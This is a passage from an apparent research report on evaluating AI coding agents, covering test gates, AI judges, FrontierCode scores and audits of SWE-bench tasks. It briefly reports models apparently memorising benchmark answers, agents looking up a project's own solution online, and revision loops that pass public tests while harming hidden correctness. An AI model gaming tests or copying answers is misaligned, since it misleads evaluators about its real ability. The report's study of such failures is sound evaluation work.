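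A relative reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting error rate. An 81% reduction would lower an error rate of 20% to 3.8%, and one of 5% to just under 1%. Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on the standard applied. Someone who cared only about behaviour would call the zero for Claude Opus 4.8's warnings a false fail, while the maintainer who wrote the blocker would call it correct.

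METR's results also cast doubt on Lu and colleagues' expectation that maintainers would approve any patch that meets their rubric's criteria. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged. So although a fixed rubric makes grading more consistent, one maintainer's rubric may not match another's judgment.

### The latest scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the patch has to fix both. These are the results at each model's best setting, in order of the version 1.1 scores:

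| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from about 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth. The gate became stricter, but the tasks also became harder, with reference solutions altering 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

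In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because a review had found subtle problems in that patch. Like METR's 68%, this suggests that merged human code is an imperfect standard for judging AI code.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Devin, which Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes as Cognition's AI software engineer. Cognition also used Devin to look for weaknesses in the rubrics, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Devin among the agents that ran models on version 1.1. The tasks are not public, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers but also prevents most outsiders from checking the rubrics. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself with its own choice of AI judge. This provides a check on the scores but not on the standards, because it uses the same tasks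 and rubrics.

In its runs, Artificial Analysis also scores an attempt zero if it exceeds the time limit, if the model refuses the task on safety grounds, or if the agent looks up the project's own solution online. An evaluator who turns these scores into pairwise results should keep the reason for each zero, because the score alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a broken patch.

### Stricter gates produce more ties

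Adding maintainers' standards to a gate lets it catch differences that tests miss, but also means that both patches fail in more pairs. On the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode's first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. If passing attempts earned about 93% of the credit on these tasks too, the pass rates were about 14% and 7%, and both models failed on at least 79% of the tasks.

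If tasks that both models failed count as ties, the override rule would give Claude Opus 4.8 a win rate of about 54%. The few tasks that both models passed could change that by at most 3 or 4 points. The win rate would therefore make the models look almost equal, even though Claude Opus 4.8's score is more than double GPT-5.5's.

Dropping the tasks where both patches fail would reveal the lead but leave at most about 10 of the 50 tasks, and probably fewer. The evaluator could instead use the blockers to rank the failing patches. A patch that misses one blocker because of its warning style is closer to mergeable than one that misses four and doesn't fix the bug. Counting missed blockers would treat a style rule and a functional fault as equal, so an evaluator could compare the functional blockers first and use the others only to break ties.

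## Audits of the tests behind the gate

A gate can enforce a standard only if its tests measure that standard correctly. If a broken program passes, the judge may still notice the bug and prefer the other program. But if a working program fails and the other passes, the judge can't correct the error, because the override rule decides the result.

### When a gate improves on the judge

Suppose one program in a pair is right and the other is wrong. The tests accept a wrong program 10% of the time and reject a right one 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. The judge picks the right program in 70% of pairs. Under the override rule, with a tie when both programs fail, the possible results are:

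| Test result | Chance | Verdict | Right results per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right program passes | 85.5% | Right program wins | 85.5 |
| Both pass | 9.5% | Judge decides, 70% accurate | 6.65 |
| Both fail | 4.5% | Tie, counted as half | 2.25 |
| Only the wrong program passes | 0.5% | Wrong program wins | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 94.4 |

The override rule is right about 94% of the time, compared with 70% for the judge alone. The improvement comes from the split pairs, where only one program passes and that program is the right one 99.4% of the time. When both programs fail, the gate does slightly worse than the judge alone, because a tie scores less than the judge's 70%.

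On split pairs, the gate helps if the passing program is the better one more often than the judge's choice is. If one program is right and the other wrong, the chance that the passing program is the right one is

(1 − f)(1 − p) / [(1 − f)(1 − p) + f·p]

where p is the chance that a wrong program passes and f is the chance that a right one fails. Even with p at 40% and f at 20%, this is 86%.

The condition is harder to meet than it appears from the formula, because the tests also pass one program and fail the other in some pairs where both are right or both are wrong. In those pairs, the passing program is no more likely than the other to be the better one. The table shows two invented sets of pairs with the error rates from the first example.

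| Per 100 pairs | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs right | 30 | 90 |
| One right, one wrong | 40 | 8 |
| Both programs wrong | 30 | 2 |
| Pairs that the tests split | 43 | 16 |
| Share of split pairs in which the better program passes | 90% | 72% |

With the stronger models, more than half of the split pairs consist of two correct programs, one of which the tests wrongly rejected. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs with one correct program and 55% of the others. It would be right on 66% of these split pairs, so the gate would still help slightly. A judge with accuracies of 95% and 60% would be right on 75%, so the gate would make the verdicts worse. As models and judges improve, an evaluator therefore needs more accurate tests to justify a gate.

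### Two correct programs

Suppose two models always write correct code and differ only in style. If the tests wrongly fail 5% of correct programs, and these errors are independent, exactly one program fails in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of pairs. In those pairs, the test error decides the winner, whichever style the judge prefers.

If the tests' errors fall equally on both models, they add noise without favouring either. But a test may require a particular function name or error message, and one model may match it more often. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 2% of model A's programs and 8% of model B's. If the judge had no preference, A's win rate would be 53%. If the judge preferred B's code in 53% of pairs, A's win rate would be 47% without the gate and just over 50% with it, so the gate would hide B's advantage.

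### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026. In February, it examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't mention. In 26, the tests checked for extra features, and the other 7 had assorted problems.

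One task asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails with an import error. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500, but the audit didn't cover the remaining 362.

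According to OpenAI, the faults made these tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. Yet Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on the benchmark and failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Newer models may be better at guessing what the original developers did, or they may have memorized it in training. OpenAI found evidence of memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests relied on a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

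A gate based on such tests rewards a model for remembering the project. A model that solves the task from its description can lose to one that has seen the answer, even if the judge prefers the first model's code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks, and the engineers counted 249, or 34.1%.

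The faults were of four main types:

- tests that enforce implementation details the instructions don't specify
- instructions that omit requirements the tests enforce
- tests that cover too little of the requested feature
- instructions that point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Tests with low coverage cause false passes, while the other faults mostly cause false fails. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. An audit that relies on AI agents may therefore miss many false passes. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

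### Other counts for SWE-bench Pro

Other researchers have audited the same 731 tasks by different standards. *One to More, More to One* excluded only tasks with published evidence of a specific fault, nearly all of it from one public audit. *SWEPatchTest* had an AI model score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100 and kept the tasks whose tests scored at least 80. Dan, Da and colleagues revised the benchmark for Scale AI, the company behind it, so their audit isn't independent.

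| Audit | Standard | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* (2026) | Published evidence of a fault | 113 | 15% |
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | Broken | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken | 249 | 34% |
| *SWEPatchTest* (2026) | Test quality below the threshold | 270 | 37% |
| Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

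Many of the repairs narrowed a script that had run a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant. Such a script can fail a correct patch because of an unrelated error, but doesn't always, so the 66% is not the share of tasks with wrong results.

Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests required something that the instructions didn't state. In one, models followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Another 34 tasks had inadequate tests. One asked for a cache, but its tests checked only what happened after an error, so a cache that never saved or returned anything would have passed.

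Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark, so here too a gate would do little to separate the strongest models.

### Names that the task leaves out

Fetanat's experiment included 257 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises whose prompts omit the function name that the tests call. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the pass@128 of the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, rose from 12.45% (32 problems) to 79.38% (204 problems).

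The second run used new answers, so chance may explain a little of the 67-point difference, but very probably not all of it. Without the names, most pairs of working programs would tie because both failed the tests. A model that happened to use the expected names, perhaps because it had seen MBPP in training, would win most of the pairs in which only one program passed.

An evaluator can avoid this by disclosing the names, but too much detail gives away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes disclosing a new name only if the reference solution defines it and the tests use it, or if the tests define it and the reference solution uses it. On 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, this rule revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, while a selection modelled on the benchmark's own hints revealed 17.2. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks with the short lists and between 92 and 95 with longer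 ones. It attempted each task only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

The tests can also check for the wrong behaviour. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), one task required a function to accept text in an additional format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three patches that did this and kept support for the old format, but all three failed an outdated check on the old format. They passed after the researchers repaired the tests.

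### Wrong patches that pass

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for false passes by auditing 4,487 attempts that had passed their benchmarks' tests. An AI agent compared each patch with the task's requirements and wrote new tests for any requirement it suspected the patch had violated. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. The new tests refuted 34.4% of the attempts.

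| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Refuted share of passes | Estimated false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |

The two sets of tests may be about equally weak, even though the refuted share is nearly four times as high on Pro as on Verified. Pro had more wrong attempts, so its tests had more chances to accept one. The last column estimates the share of wrong attempts that the tests accepted, assuming that every attempt that failed was wrong. That share is 24% on both benchmarks, with 61 of 256 wrong attempts accepted on Verified and 219 of 930 on Pro.

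The true rates are higher if some of the failed attempts were correct, and lower if the AI agents refuted some correct patches.

The false-pass rate is p in the break-even formula. In the first example, raising it from 10% to 24% lowers the override rule's accuracy from 94% to 90%, still far above the judge's 70%. The tests also compare well with older judges. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eight judges, and the best, GPT-4-turbo, approved about half of the wrong programs.

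Other estimates for SWE-bench Verified vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) puts the figure at 26.8%, but it counts a patch as wrong if it fails any new test that the reference solution passes. A patch can behave differently from the reference on some input and still do what the task asked. Yao and colleagues report that in an earlier study comparing patches with references, reviewers could confirm that only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined were incorrect.

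*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies but does not pool their error rates, because the studies sampled different patches and judged them by different rules. An evaluator who wants the false-pass rate for a particular comparison has to measure it on the programs being compared.

False passes can also change rankings. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 coding agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and the runner-up's from 77.4% to 65.4%, which put the runner-up first. If a judge called a tie whenever both patches passed or both failed, and ties counted as half a win, the original leader's win rate against the runner-up would fall from 50.7% to 48.4%.

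### What a single test contributes

*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined tests one at a time. For a pair of programs, one correct and one incorrect, a test is informative if only the correct program passes, misleading if only the incorrect one passes, and uninformative if both get the same result.

The two programs from the beginning of the report illustrate all three kinds of test. Program A, which has the bug, and Program B, which is correct, both pass the test with positive numbers, so that test is uninformative. Only B passes the test with negative numbers, which makes that test informative. The careless test, which expects 0 for an empty list, is misleading because only A passes it. Both programs fail a suite that contains all three tests, so the override rule can't distinguish between them.

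Over many programs, a test's value depends on how much more often correct programs pass it than wrong ones do. If 95% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones pass a test, then for a random pair of one correct and one wrong program, the test is informative 38% of the time, misleading 3% and uninformative 59%.

Sun and colleagues used about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model. For 18.8% of the HumanEval tests and 26.3% of the MBPP tests, wrong programs passed more often than correct ones. These shares exclude tests that every program passed or every program failed, so they overstate how often a randomly chosen test would mislead. Professionally written tests should also contain fewer mistakes than these.

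A misleading test does more damage in a gate, where programs must pass every test, than in a ranking by number of tests passed. One bad test among 500 has little influence on the ranking, but it can cause the gate to reject a correct program.

The method in *ACES* finds misleading tests without knowing which programs are correct. It ranks the programs by their results on all the tests but one, then checks whether the highly ranked programs tend to pass the remaining test. If they don't, that test gets less weight. On HumanEval, the better version of the method put a correct program first on 84.15% of problems, compared with 80.49% when every test counted equally.

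The simpler version recognised at least 94.8% of the informative tests, but it also gave positive weight to about half of the misleading ones on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP. Most of these were only slightly misleading, which limits the harm. The method can also fail if most programs and tests share a mistake, because a correct test would then look like an outlier.

### Revisions that pass the public tests

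A gate becomes less reliable if the system writing the code can use the gate's tests. If each wrong program independently has a 10% chance of passing and the system tries ten of them, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

Kadam tested a loop in which a code-analysis tool lists problems with a program and a model revises it. A gate of public tests was supposed to stop revisions from breaking the code, and Kadam measured correctness with hidden tests. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, the loop lowered pass@1 by as much as 9.94 points, or about 16 of the 164 problems, compared with the model's first answer.

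The analysis tool found fewer problems in the revised code, but an AI judge rated that code lower than code from a simpler method, which generated several programs and kept the best. An evaluator who used only the public tests and the tool's count could therefore have concluded that the loop improved the code.

Kadam warns against assuming the same loss on new problems. HumanEval+ is probably contaminated, and the strongest models score near its maximum. A model may have memorised a correct first answer, in which case any revision is more likely to break it than to improve it. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. The result shows that a gate of public tests can miss serious damage, but it doesn't show how often this happens on unfamiliar tasks.

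### Comparing the remedies

Adding tests, the simplest remedy, reduces false passes but can increase false fails. If each test has an independent 0.1% chance of rejecting a correct program, 50 tests would reject about 5% of correct programs and 500 would reject 39%. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests enforced details of the reference solution. Excluding those tasks lowers the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%.

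Tests written in advance also miss many mistakes. On three other benchmarks, Yao and colleagues found that tests from the *SWE-ABS* method caught only 9.9% of the attempts their own individual audits had refuted. Running the tests from a few audits on every attempt at the same task caught 72.4%, for about 15% of the cost. But the individual audits didn't support about half of the resulting rejections, which Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to unclear task descriptions.

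Individual audits create a problem for pairwise comparison because one program may get a more thorough audit than the other. The evaluator should run every new test on both programs.

Checking tests against many solutions can expose both kinds of error, and even two solutions help. Crupi and colleagues checked 460 tasks from the CoderEval benchmark before using it. The reference solution failed the tests on 59 tasks. The tests for another 27 accepted an empty function or one that returned a fixed value such as zero.

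A reference solution will pass tests written to match it even if they are too strict, so finding overly strict tests requires correct solutions by other people. For each task with revised instructions, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer write a solution without seeing the original task or the reference solution. They released the revision only if the engineer's code passed. FrontierCode's adapted tests address the same problem automatically.

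Human review is slow. Scale AI's engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. As with a soft gate, an evaluator can save time by reviewing only the split pairs in which the judge prefers the failing program, or about 10 of every 100 pairs in the first worked example on win rates. If the task doesn't require the behaviour that the program got wrong, the reviewer should remove the test and score both programs again.

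This review would miss false passes when both programs pass, and false fails when the judge also prefers the wrong program or when both programs fail. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining pairs would show how common those errors are. METR similarly checked some failing patches for false fails.

If the judge has already compared every pair, an evaluator can report the win rate with and without the gate with almost no extra work. Reporting both shows whether the winner depends on the tests, though it doesn't correct any errors. If the winner does depend on them, the evaluator can recalculate the result without the tasks labeled faulty in published audits. A lead that disappears when those tasks are removed may come from matching the names and messages that the tests expect, rather than from better code.
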